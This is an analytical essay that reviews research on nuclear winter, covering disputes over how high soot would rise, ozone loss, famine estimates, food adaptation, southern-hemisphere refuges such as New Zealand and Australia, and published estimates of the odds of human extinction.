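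Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory reached a very different conclusion in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke instead of assuming how high the soot would go. Their simulated fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, not much less than 5 Tg, but most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres and rain soon removed it. The effects on global temperature were small and ended within five years.

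The Los Alamos team also ran their climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed where Mills's group had put it, and got results similar to those of earlier studies. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about the effect of soot in the stratosphere but disagree about how it would get there.

Alan Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a rebuttal in 2019. Their main objection was that the Los Alamos team had modelled the wrong kind of place. The team had chosen a suburb of Atlanta, partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. By Robock's calculation, the suburb had only 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre in the area that such a bomb would burn and 9.1 across the whole simulated area. Both figures are far too low for a firestorm. The simulation also used dry air and covered only 40 minutes of fire, whereas the wartime fires lasted for hours.

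Dry air matters because water vapour releases heat when it condenses in a rising plume, pushing the smoke higher. Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), including Toon and Bardeen, tested this in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* by varying the weather in simulated fires. Higher humidity raised the smoke and had the largest effect of anything they tried, while stronger winds kept the smoke lower. The model did not let rain wash out any smoke, so it probably exaggerates how much moisture helps smoke reach high altitudes.

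In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner's group ran new simulations with more fuel. Raising the fuel from about 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre only doubled the soot, and raising it to 720 multiplied the soot by about six. They concluded that a very dense fire runs short of oxygen, so extra fuel adds less and less soot. They argued that the first intense burst of burning matters most, and that rubble from collapsed concrete buildings would smoulder instead of feeding a firestorm. They also said they had overestimated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100, because their model turned all the burned carbon into soot. If so, their estimate of 3.7 Tg should have been between 0.04 and 0.4 Tg.

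But the reply conceded that the original simulation had not produced a firestorm, and that the effect of condensing water needed more work.

Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, then tested both sides' assumptions about fuel in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. In their simulations, fires that burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre had no effect on the global climate. With 160 kilograms per square metre and 100 simultaneous firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface, by 1 to 1.5°C according to ZME Science. The loss of sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

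| | Mills's group, 2014 | Los Alamos, 2018 | Livermore, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square metre | More than 100 kg in the main targets | About 10 kg | 10 kg or 160 kg |
| Height of the soot | Assumed: 9 to 13.5 km | Simulated: mostly below 12 km | Simulated: low with 10 kg, stratosphere with 160 kg |
| Effect on climate | Coldest in 1,000 years, for a decade or more | Small, for up to 5 years | None with 10 kg; about 4 years of reduced sunlight with 160 kg |

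Ross explains much of the disagreement by where the scientists work. University researchers have mostly found severe effects, while weapons laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear arms, have mostly played them down. Where scientists work may explain which assumptions they find natural, but the study from Livermore, a weapons laboratory, doesn't fit the pattern very well, since it found substantial cooling when it assumed dense cities. Many of the university scientists also favour disarmament, and Coupe and colleagues call for it in their paper.

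Robock's side has the better argument about fuel, because a spacious American suburb is a poor model for central Karachi or Mumbai. Los Alamos has a stronger case on how high the smoke would rise, since simulating the plume is better in principle than assuming a height based on Hamburg and one Canadian forest fire. Whether concrete cities would have firestorms remains open. In 2019 Reisner said recent simulations of a 100-kiloton bomb over Los Angeles or Chicago had not produced one.

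None of these papers simulates a full-scale exchange. If modern cities would not burn in firestorms, the 150-Tg estimate is also much too high. But Reisner estimated that attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region could significantly affect the climate, and a full-scale exchange could hit many more.

### What official reviews have found

The US National Academies published their review in June 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos and Livermore, paid for it, but the committee included university climate scientists as well as laboratory staff. It proposed four scenarios for future studies:

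- a large war between major powers, with 2,000 warheads
- a moderate one, with 400
- a war between regional powers, with 150
- a single explosion

The National Academies found that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's stockpiles could supply. Some also assumed that countries would use their entire arsenals. The committee thought using about half was more plausible, because a government would keep some weapons to deter other enemies.

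Those two points would lower the soot estimates considerably. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 Tg instead of the 150 Tg from 4,400. If half of the 2,000 hit places with little to burn, the total would be about 34 Tg. This is rough arithmetic, and the committee made no similar calculation. It ran no models of its own and declined to say how any of its four scenarios would affect the climate.

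The committee explained that uncertainty grows with each step from explosion to harvest. It considered the climate's behaviour fairly well understood, and found the largest gaps in knowledge about how the war would unfold, how cities would burn, what the smoke would contain, and how ecosystems and people would respond. It recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. According to Toon, no federal agency had set up a research programme by October 2026.

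Radioactive fallout was outside the committee's task, so the review does not consider people who would face cold, hunger and radiation together.

The United Nations has also appointed an independent scientific panel to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war at local, regional and global scales. Its report, due in 2027, will be the first such UN study since 1988. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works on disarmament, describes the panel as still at work in November 2026.

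### Ozone and ultraviolet light

Soot in the stratosphere would also damage the ozone layer. In Coupe's simulation, soot heats the part of the stratosphere with the most ozone by more than 100°C for about three years. The heat speeds up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone. Nitrogen oxides from the fireballs and extra water vapour increase the ozone loss.

Estimates of ozone loss have grown as models have included more chemistry. For a regional war with 5 Tg of soot, Mills's group found that the world would lose 20 to 25 percent of its ozone. UCAR's *WACCM Model Simulates Global Environmental Effects of a Regional Nuclear War* estimates that harmful summer ultraviolet would increase by 30 to 80 percent over the middle latitudes as a result. In 2025 Simchan Yook and colleagues added chlorine and bromine from burning city materials, and the estimated ozone loss rose to about 40 percent.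 For a war with 150 Tg of soot, Bardeen's group found in 2021 that the loss would peak at about 75 percent.

*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that ultraviolet light does not simply increase with the size of the war. In the 150-Tg simulation, soot at first blocks so much sunlight that UV-B, the kind that causes most sunburn, falls by about 90 percent within six months. The soot then thins out faster than the ozone recovers, and by the eighth or ninth year UV-B is about 40 percent above normal worldwide and more than double normal over Antarctica.

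The UV index rises more steeply than UV-B as a whole, because it gives extra weight to the wavelengths that damage skin most. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme. Between the sixth and tenth years after the 150-Tg war, the index exceeds 35 in the tropics.

Xu and colleagues also estimated that a regional war would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra skin cancer deaths worldwide in the first 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over a century. After the larger war, they expect about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths than normal in the first 15 years, because the early years would be dark. They assumed people would spend as much time outdoors as before, and did not subtract those whom the war or famine would kill.

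Even the higher estimates of skin cancer are tiny compared with the other effects of a nuclear war, so skin cancer could not threaten the species. The effect on food is more worrying, because survivors would face strong ultraviolet light just as the weather became warm enough to farm again. Xu's group did not measure what this light would do to crops, animals or plankton. The ozone estimates are also uncertain. The National Academies note that most studies treat the smoke as pure soot, which may exaggerate ozone loss in the upper stratosphere but underestimate it lower down.

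### The asteroid and the arsenals of the 1980s

The closest natural comparison is the asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago. It set much of the world's vegetation on fire, and about 75 percent of known species died out, including all the dinosaurs except birds. Simulations of the aftermath use tens of thousands of teragrams of soot. Even 20,000 teragrams would be more than 130 times as much as in the war Coupe simulated.

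The asteroid also blocked much more sunlight than a nuclear war would. After the impact, light fell well below 1 percent of normal, roughly the level at which photosynthesis in the ocean stops. With 150 Tg of soot, 30 to 40 percent of normal sunlight would still reach the ground on average, although parts of the polar regions would get less than 5 percent in the first summer. Even on pessimistic assumptions, a full-scale war today would therefore be much milder than the mass extinction the asteroid caused.

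The comparison is less reassuring for the arsenals of the mid-1980s. Redfern and colleagues note that the 70,000 warheads then in existence far outnumbered the military targets, so a nuclear war would almost certainly have included attacks on cities.

The soot would not have risen in proportion to the number of weapons, because the urban area available to burn is limited. WHO's estimate of 350 square kilometres for the lethal area of a 1-Mt bomb with a superfire implies about 75 square kilometres for a 100-kiloton bomb. At that rate, the 4,400 weapons in Coupe's scenario could burn about 330,000 square kilometres, more than all the urban land in the United States. Most additional weapons would have hit places that were already burning, military sites with little fuel, or cities in other countries.

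Suppose, as a guess, that a war in 1986 would have put two or three times as much soot into the stratosphere, or 300 to 450 Tg. Each equal layer of soot blocks about the same share of the light that reaches it. If 150 Tg lets through 35 percent of the light, then 300 Tg lets through about 12 percent (0.35²) and 450 Tg about 4 percent (0.35³).

The extra soot would probably cause less additional cooling than the first 150 Tg, because most of the sunlight would already be blocked. The National Academies expect the cooling to level off in this way. More soot would also form larger clumps and fall out sooner. But plants need light as well as warmth, and 4 percent of normal sunlight is close to the darkness that followed the asteroid. On these rough numbers, the arsenals of 1986 could have produced only about 2 percent as much soot as the asteroid but still made the first year nearly as dark for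 many plants.

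## Where could people have lived through a nuclear winter?

A nuclear winter would kill mainly through hunger, so people would be most likely to survive in places that could still produce food. Even under the most pessimistic of the main famine estimates, about a billion people would have enough to eat.

### Five billion deaths

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues published the best-known estimate in the journal Nature Food in 2022. They found that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

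Xia's team used a climate model to work out how six amounts of soot in the stratosphere, from 5 to 150 Tg, would change sunlight, temperature and rainfall. They put the results into a model of ocean fisheries and a crop model that simulated maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat around the world. They assumed all other crops would decline by the average of those four, and meat and milk would decline in line with the animals' feed, a little under half of which comes from pasture.

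| Soot | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food at the end of Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

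The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes attacks on the United States, Russia, China and four American allies.

With 5 Tg of soot, the world's crops provide 7 percent fewer calories on average over the first five years. With 47 Tg, the loss reaches 50 percent. With 150 Tg, farmland cools by almost 15°C, and the loss reaches about 90 percent three to four years after the war. The growth of the plankton that fish depend on falls less, by 37 percent at most. But wild sea fish supply only about 0.5 percent of the calories people eat, so even a much larger catch could not replace the crops.

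Xia's team calculated how many people each country's available food could support in Year 2 at 1,911 kilocalories per person a day. They counted everyone else as having no food, but did not simulate deaths. With 150 Tg of soot, about 1.36 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study have enough food and 5.34 billion have none.

They assumed that countries would stop trading food, that people would eat all the stored food during the first year, and that farmers would keep planting the same crops in the same places. Half the grain now fed to livestock would go to people instead.

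Much of the hunger in the smallest war, which produces 5 Tg of soot, would come from the end of trade. By the same method, stopping trade in 2010 without a war would have left about 5 percent of people, or 350 million, without food. That is more than the 255 million in the 5-Tg case, which assumes people eat some of the grain now fed to livestock. If countries shared all their food equally, wasted none and ate all the livestock's grain, everyone could survive even with 47 Tg of soot, but not with 150 Tg.

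The estimate of deaths is too high if farmers adapt, but it could be too low because the crop model leaves out ultraviolet light, killing frosts, the loss of pollinating insects, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser. The worst year for crops also comes after year 2, so some of the 1.36 billion would run out of food later.

The largest group of survivors might be in India. With 150 Tg of soot, the United States, Russia and China would each lose about 99 percent of their food, while India, which nobody attacks in that scenario, would lose 65 percent. The remaining 35 percent would keep more than 400 million of the 1.2 billion people India had in 2010 on their usual diet, or more people on smaller rations. However, the failure of the monsoon would make later years very hard there.

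### Changing what people grow and eat

Farmers would switch crops where maize no longer ripened. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) used a different crop model to test how much this would help. If farmers changed nothing, the calories from six major crops fell by 23 percent with 16 Tg of soot, 53 percent with 47 Tg and 85 percent with 150 Tg, in each scenario's worst year. In the mildest case, the best response was to plant more rice and maize, which yield a lot of calories. In the most severe case, farmers had to plant much of their land with crops that tolerate cold, such as rapeseed. This roughly doubled production, from about 15 percent of normal to 30 percent, which would still mean a terrible famine.

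*Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* reports similar results from another model, which includes damage from ultraviolet light and lets farmers choose faster-maturing varieties when the weather is colder. Maize production still falls by 7 percent with 5 Tg of soot and by 80 percent with 150 Tg.

Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, ran the first experiment to check these models against real plants. They grew wheat, canola (a kind of rapeseed) and potatoes in chambers with the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. In the tropical chamber, at 18 to 20°C, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60 percent of the world average. Canola and potato yields appeared nearly normal, based on single pots.

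In dim temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers could gather 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but they expected a machine to recover much less from a flattened crop. This would be a bigger problem for a country that relies on combine harvesters to feed tens of millions of people than for a village that harvests by hand. The experiment was small (the tropical wheat result comes from six pots), but it is direct evidence that food plants can grow in such dim light.

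Tropical farmers would also need to learn to deal with frost. *A Transfer of Agricultural Practices from North to Equatorial Regions* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2025) suggests that they could copy northern methods, including cold-hardy crops and simple protection for the plants.

The most optimistic studies add what supporters call resilient foods, which depend less on a normal climate. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, by Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, models five: cool-tolerant crops, greenhouse crops, seaweed, sugar from wood and crop waste, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. The model tracks food month by month for ten years after a war that produces 150 Tg of soot, and calculates the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month.

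With no food trade and no adaptation, that share is 15 percent, or a little over a billion people. The table shows how it rises with trade and adaptation.

| Measures, each added to those above | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and less food for animals and biofuel | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing, and feeding people before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

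The bottom right figure means that the world could produce enough food for everyone, even in a severe nuclear winter. Rivers and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on survival, because they leave out wrecked infrastructure, continued fighting, economic collapse and the loss of trade in seeds and fertiliser. Most of the team work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes resilient foods, but they are open about the difficulties.

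The food production that Rivers and colleagues propose would be hard to expand fast enough. Seaweed farms would have to grow by 2,100 square kilometres a day, which would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, compared with the roughly 224 tonnes a day the world made in 2016. The greenhouses would cover 190 million hectares, roughly the area of Mexico. The researchers think governments would have to spend $30 million to $300 million on research and trial plants before the war to make such a rapid expansion work.

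The other difficulty is producing new food before stocks run out. Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* that stocks would last three to six months. Large amounts of seaweed and wood sugar might be available after about six months, and bacterial protein after about a year. They found that a diet of these foods need not cause life-threatening deficiencies, though it might provide too little vitamin D, E and K.

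Trade would probably not continue as assumed in the right-hand column. Governments banned food exports during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, in the first months of Covid-19 and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, all much smaller shocks than a nuclear winter. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) used a network model of the grain trade and found that a severe loss of sunlight would cut food imports by 50 to 100 percent in many countries. The 109 percent result is therefore physically possible, but the actual outcome would probably be much closer to 15 percent, at least in the first year or two.

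This gap matters enormously for the death toll but much less for the survival of the species. Small groups would need seed potatoes, land that doesn't freeze all summer and enough food to last until the first harvest, but not a worldwide seaweed industry.

### Why the south would suffer less

The Southern Hemisphere has no nuclear-armed states today and few obvious targets, so most of it would escape blast and fire. It would also receive far less fallout. In the 5,300-Mt war described earlier, the average dose there was about 4 percent of the dose in the north.

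Soot would also reach the Southern Hemisphere, though somewhat less of it than in the north. The sea makes a larger difference. It covers most of the hemisphere and cools more slowly than land, partly because warmer water keeps mixing up to the surface, and winds carry the milder sea air over nearby coasts. With 150 Tg of soot, North American summers would be more than 20°C colder, while New Zealand would cool by up to 5°C.

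The season could also help people in the south. In most models, the war starts in May, when farmers in much of the south would have just brought in their harvest. Food stocks in the north would be close to their lowest, with the next harvest still in the field.

The 1815 eruption of Tambora, an Indonesian volcano, provides some evidence for this advantage. It caused the "year without a summer" in Europe. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* (Wilson, Valler and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 large islands with places at the same latitude on the nearest continent. In 1816 the islands were 0.39°C colder than in a period before the eruption, while places 1,000 kilometres inland were 0.57°C colder. From 1815 to 1818, southern islands cooled by 0.22°C on average and northern ones by 0.34°C. Only 12 islands had records of hunger or its absence, and the four with definite food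 shortages were all in the North Atlantic: Great Britain, Ireland, Iceland and Newfoundland.

About half of the islands had no local climate data, so the comparison relies on a climate model for those. Tambora was also a far smaller shock than 150 Tg of soot would be, so it supports the pattern of cooling but is weak evidence of whether an island could cope with a much larger drop in temperature.

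In an August 2026 review, Jehn and colleagues cite studies that favour Peru, Chile, southern Africa and the equatorial regions in general, as well as southern islands. They mention the high Andes near the equator as a place to store food. Frozen ground would be another reason to avoid the north, because it could break most drinking-water systems beyond 25 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Miami.

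### Could New Zealand feed itself?

New Zealand has studied its prospects more than most countries have. In 1987 the New Zealand Planning Council, a government advisory body, considered a nuclear war of 5,000 to 6,000 megatons in the Northern Hemisphere in July that ended all of New Zealand's foreign trade. It assumed that the following spring would be 3°C colder than normal, the summer 2°C colder and the next 18 months 1°C colder.

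In *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) combine that scenario with other New Zealand research from the time. Pasture would grow 19 to 36 percent less in the first year and 11 to 17 percent less in the second. A 3°C drop would delay the wheat in Canterbury, a large farming region, by about 40 days, and might stop grain from ripening at all in Southland, at the bottom of the South Island. These losses would be serious for a farming country, but they would not cause a famine, because New Zealand exports most of its food.

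Wilson and his colleagues also considered a war with no nuclear winter, a mild winter with 5 Tg of soot, and a severe one with 150 Tg, which would cut New Zealand's food production by 61 percent. They found that wheat and carrots were the mix of frost-resistant crops that could feed the country's 5.1 million people from the least land. But current production of frost-resistant crops would fall 26 percent short of what people need even without a nuclear winter, and 71 percent short in the severe one.

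Current production covers 74 percent of needs, so 39 percent of that production would cover 29 percent, leaving a gap of 71 percent. New Zealand could therefore still feed about 1.5 million people on frost-resistant crops alone.

The shortfall results from what farmers plant today, not a lack of land. At New Zealand's usual wheat yield of 9.9 tonnes per hectare, one hectare provides enough energy and protein for about 44 people. If yields fell by 61 percent, it would feed 17. Feeding the whole population would then take about 300,000 hectares, or a little over 1 percent of the country.

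New Zealand's food exports, mostly milk powder and other dairy products, could provide 3.9 times the energy its people eat. If these exports fell by 61 percent, they would still provide about 1.5 times what everyone needs. But the country's dairy farming currently depends on diesel, fertiliser, daily milk collection and large factories, so Wilson and colleagues doubt that New Zealand could rely on it.

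### Fuel, medicine and spare parts

The same weakness affects almost everything New Zealand grows, because its farms import seeds, diesel, machine parts, fertiliser and pesticides. The country makes some nitrogen fertiliser, and Jehn and colleagues report that the phosphorus already in the soil might last for years or decades. Fuel would run out much sooner, stopping the tractors, the milk lorries and the ships between the two main islands. People who depend on insulin or other imported drugs would die when stocks ran out, even if there was enough food.

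This dependence could endanger even a country that is otherwise well placed to survive. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) names Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most resilient island nations. Boyd and Wilson compared 38 countries on 13 factors, such as food production, energy and manufacturing, according to The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023). But they warn that New Zealand could see "rapid societal breakdown" without trade, because its energy supply is precarious and it cannot manufacture many essential components.

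Boyd and Wilson looked for places that could keep a complex technological society going and help restart one elsewhere. A country that lost its electricity, hospitals and central government would not qualify, even if most of its people survived. For the survival of the species, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu may be nearly as valuable as Australia. They have little industry but produce plenty of food, and Jehn and colleagues think that some such islands could keep up traditional ways of life after a catastrophe. Even in the most severe scenarios, Boyd and Wilson expected "pockets of survivors around the planet".

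Preparation would greatly affect how many people survived. In a University of Otago press release about the island study, the researchers said they knew of no New Zealand plan for such a catastrophe, or of any decision about who would have priority if rationing began.

### No place is safe from everything

In a 2026 review, Jehn and colleagues examined 152 documents on nuclear winter, volcanic eruptions, asteroids, pandemics, cyberattacks, solar storms and electromagnetic pulses. They found no place that is resilient to every hazard. Australia is resilient to the widest range, and it is the only country identified in earlier studies as resilient in all three of the review's categories: loss of sunlight, loss of infrastructure and disease.

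Australia is well placed to withstand a loss of sunlight. It is far from the likely wars, grows a large surplus of food in several climate zones, and has its own coal and gas. In Xia's model, Australian wheat declines only slightly or even grows better in the cooler weather. The review describes Tasmania, a temperate farming island off the south coast, as possibly a refuge within a refuge. Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand are the next best placed.

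Many of the qualities that would help a country survive conflict with each other. An isolated country can close its borders to keep out disease but will struggle to replace a broken transformer. Large industries can make emergency food, but they depend on digital systems and long supply chains. Iceland has fish, cheap energy and few neighbours, but it is so far north that it would face severe cold.

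Jehn's team presents the ranking as an illustration, because they counted how often studies named a country as resilient and added their own inferences about other countries. They acknowledge that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. One of those researchers, Matt Boyd, also co-wrote the review. Uruguay has stable institutions and plenty of food, but it may rank lower only because few people have studied it.

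If anything, that bias is reassuring, since it suggests that some refuges are missing from the literature. The review also sets a high standard for resilience. A society must maintain its essential functions and its people's welfare, which is much harder than keeping some people alive.

### What could go wrong in a refuge

A well-fed country might attract desperate people, and fighting over food could ruin its farms. Xia's team expected refugees from Asia to head for Australia and New Zealand. But most would have to cross wide seas with little fuel, and those who arrived would be survivors too. If there were only enough food for one person in ten, the other nine might starve, but that would not end the population. Crowding could end it only if people also destroyed the next harvest, for example by eating all the seed and breeding animals. The species would continue if just a few refuges avoided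 this, though the best outcome would require all of them to do so.

Australia might be attacked. Jehn and colleagues think its risk may be higher than that of other southern countries because it is an American ally and hosts American military facilities. About two-thirds of Australians live in the state and territory capitals. If bombs killed all of them, about 9 million people would remain. Attackers would have little reason to strike Vanuatu, Uruguay or Botswana, and no reason to strike every small town in the Southern Hemisphere.

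Disease would spread easily among hungry people without clean water or medicine. Islands have an advantage, as they did against Covid-19, when they had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* ranks Australia, New Zealand and Iceland as the best island refuges from a pandemic, which largely overlaps with the list for nuclear winter. Epidemics after a war could kill a large share of the survivors, but to kill them all, an infection would have to reach scattered communities after most shipping and air travel had stopped.

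After the soot cleared, the strong ultraviolet light would be worst in the tropics and far south, where many of the refuges are. People could cover up and work early or late in the day, but crops would stay exposed. Even so, in the maize model that includes ultraviolet damage, a fifth of normal production remains after the largest war. Seaweed would have some protection under water. The damage to whole ecosystems is less certain, and a collapse of pollinators or soil life could make farming much harder for years.

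The collapse of order is probably the greatest danger to a modern country. If money, policing and transport failed, people could starve in cities while food rotted on farms. In a study of a cold period that began in 536, societies with broad political participation coped better than others, according to Jehn and colleagues, so collapse is not inevitable. Collapse would do the least harm to people who depend little on the state. For example, smallholders who use little fertiliser or fuel could keep growing about as much as the weather allowed.

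Each of these dangers would reduce the number of survivors, but there is no obvious way that any one of them would kill everyone. Several together would be worse. Suppose that New Zealand could feed only the 1.5 million people mentioned above, and that each of the five dangers then killed half of the remaining people. About 47,000 would survive, well above the few thousand probably needed to continue the species. To reduce them to 5,000, each danger would have to kill more than two-thirds, and something similar would have to happen in every other refuge.

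This calculation is only a rough guide. The dangers would make one another worse, since a breakdown of order spreads disease and hungry refugees can bring down a government. Refuges in one country also share weather. But a single cause is much less likely to destroy a dairy farm in Waikato, a fishing village in Chile and a potato field in Bolivia at the same time, because these places depend on different foods and would face different neighbours.

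### Would the Cold War have been worse?

The arsenals of the 1980s were several times larger than today's, and a war then might have reached more of the Southern Hemisphere. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons in that decade, so the hemisphere has only fairly recently been free of nuclear-armed states. But it had few targets, and the extra warheads would mostly have fallen on the superpowers and their allies.

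Other changes since then have made people more vulnerable. In the mid-1980s the world had about 5 billion people, and nearly 60 percent lived in the countryside. Far more families than today grew their own food, saved their own seed and ploughed with animals. They depended less on trade and not at all on digital systems. For the same amount of soot, a larger share of people outside the war zone would probably have survived then than would today.

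The crop studies above go no higher than 150 Tg of soot, but a full-scale exchange in 1986 could have put 300 to 450 Tg into the stratosphere, according to the rough guess in the previous section. That could have cut sunlight to between 4 and 12 percent of normal at first. At 4 percent, harvests might have failed everywhere for a year or more, even in the best refuges, and people would have had to live on the food they already had.

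New Zealand had about 70 million sheep in the early 1980s, more than twenty for each person. If each sheep provided 15 kilograms of lean meat, the flock could have met the whole population's energy needs for about seven months, and the country's cattle could have extended that to well over a year. People cannot live for long on lean meat alone, but New Zealanders would also have had fat, milk, grain and fish. Slaughtering so many animals and preserving the meat would have been a huge job, although the cold would have helped, and farmers would have had to keep some breeding stock alive on poor pasture.

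Stored grain could also have lasted some people much longer than the usual estimates. A stock that feeds everyone for three to six months would feed a tenth of them for two and a half to five years. This assumes that the other nine-tenths die early or never reach the food. In most cities people would have shared or fought over the grain, and much of it would have spoiled. But a farming district with a full grain store and few neighbours could have fed its people for nearly that long.

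A Cold War nuclear winter would have caused extinction only if the darkness and cold had outlasted the food of the best-supplied communities in every refuge. Light would have begun to return as the soot clumped and fell, probably within the first few years. Potatoes and hardy grains can yield something in dim, cool conditions. Survival in some places therefore still looks much more likely than extinction, though this is less certain than for a war today because nobody has modelled harvests in a winter that dark.

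## What odds have analysts given to extinction by nuclear war?

Most published estimates of the chance that nuclear war will wipe out humanity this century are 1 percent or lower. Few writers have argued that a war would probably kill everyone. Those who did most to spread the idea usually claimed only that nobody could rule it out.

### Who said it could happen

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and ten scientists, including Albert Einstein, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They were thinking mainly of fallout, but it would be far too weak to kill most people in the Southern Hemisphere.

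The journalist Jonathan Schell made the best-known case that nuclear war could cause extinction in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which relied heavily on damage to the ozone layer. A National Academy of Sciences committee had estimated in 1975 that a 10,000-Mt war could destroy 30 to 70 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's ozone. Schell feared that ultraviolet light would blind animals and damage plants, and that the harm would spread through ecosystems in ways nobody could foresee. He admitted that he could not show extinction would follow. But he thought people should treat the possibility as a certainty, because extinction would be total and permanent, and humanity has only one Earth and cannot experiment on it.

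Schell's argument is about how to act and doesn't help with estimating the odds. It would also apply equally to a chance of one in two and one in a million, which is a problem because governments have to choose between dangers.

In December 1983 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, Carl Sagan and 18 other scientists published a paper in the journal *Science* as a companion to the first nuclear winter study. They thought the human population could conceivably fall to prehistoric levels or below, and wrote that extinction "cannot be excluded". They were most worried about cold and darkness spreading to the Southern Hemisphere. Later models show that soot would spread there, but that the oceans would keep many places much milder. In 1986 Thompson and Schneider, who had compared the likely weather to autumn, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that a global apocalypse had become extremely improbable.

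Sagan also explained why even a small chance would matter. He estimated that extinction would prevent about 500 trillion future lives, assuming the population stayed the same for ten million years, which he took as a typical lifetime for a successful species.

More recently, Steven Starr of the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* that nuclear war could cause human extinction. Starr expects such a war to produce up to 180 Tg of soot, eliminate growing seasons for a decade or more, and cause a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Starr expects most people to starve and doubts that the few survivors could live in a radioactive and toxic environment.

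Starr gives reasons to expect that most people would die, but almost none to expect that everyone would. By Starr's own figures, the Southern Hemisphere would still get 65 percent of its normal sunlight. Starr concedes that extinction is "debatable" and thinks the question doesn't need to be settled because the danger is already terrible enough.

### The case against

Brian Martin, a physicist and peace activist in Australia, found little or no scientific basis for the idea of nuclear extinction in a 1982 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*. He expected a major war to kill 400 to 450 million people, about a tenth of humanity, mostly in the Northern Hemisphere. He suggested that so many people believed otherwise because some campaigners exaggerated to stir others into action and some Westerners confused the end of their own societies with the end of the world. His death toll is out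 of date because it leaves out nuclear winter, but his point that deaths would be concentrated in the Northern Hemisphere has held up well.

Luke Oman, who co-wrote the 2007 study of a war with 150 Tg of soot, told the researcher Carl Shulman in a 2012 interview that he put the chance of nobody surviving such a war at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. His closest comparison was the Toba eruption, which humans survived without modern technology, and he expected smaller effects in island countries such as New Zealand. Toba is a weak comparison because it may have cooled the world much less than 150 Tg of soot would.

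Ladish puts the chance of extinction after a full-scale exchange below 1 percent, and thinks only the change in climate could plausibly cause it. Small groups, Ladish argues, could seize enough stored food to last for years while they learned to produce more. Ladish also finds the Los Alamos team more convincing than Robock's group, and expects military planners to avoid targeting some cities because they know about nuclear winter. That last point is weak, because war plans are secret and a leader under attack might not follow them. Ladish acknowledged that nobody had yet studied in depth how well people could adapt.

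In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez took up part of that problem by asking whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She considered three cases. In the mildest, half of humanity dies but buildings and roads survive. In the second, there is a nuclear winter, infrastructure is wrecked, and 800 million people survive. In the worst, only 800,000 survive. She judged extinction fairly unlikely even in the worst case, because the survivors would inherit food and tools and live in many separate groups.

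The risk of extinction depends heavily on the number of groups. If each of 20 groups independently has a 90 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is about 12 percent (0.9^20). With 100 groups, it is about 1 in 38,000. The real risk would be higher because the same cold or disease could affect many groups at once, but some groups would probably have much better than a 10 percent chance of surviving.

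### Two kinds of odds

These figures give the chance of extinction if a war happens. Other analysts estimate the chance that nuclear war will cause extinction within a certain period, which also depends on how likely a war is:

chance of extinction by nuclear war in a period = chance of a war in that period × chance of extinction if it happens

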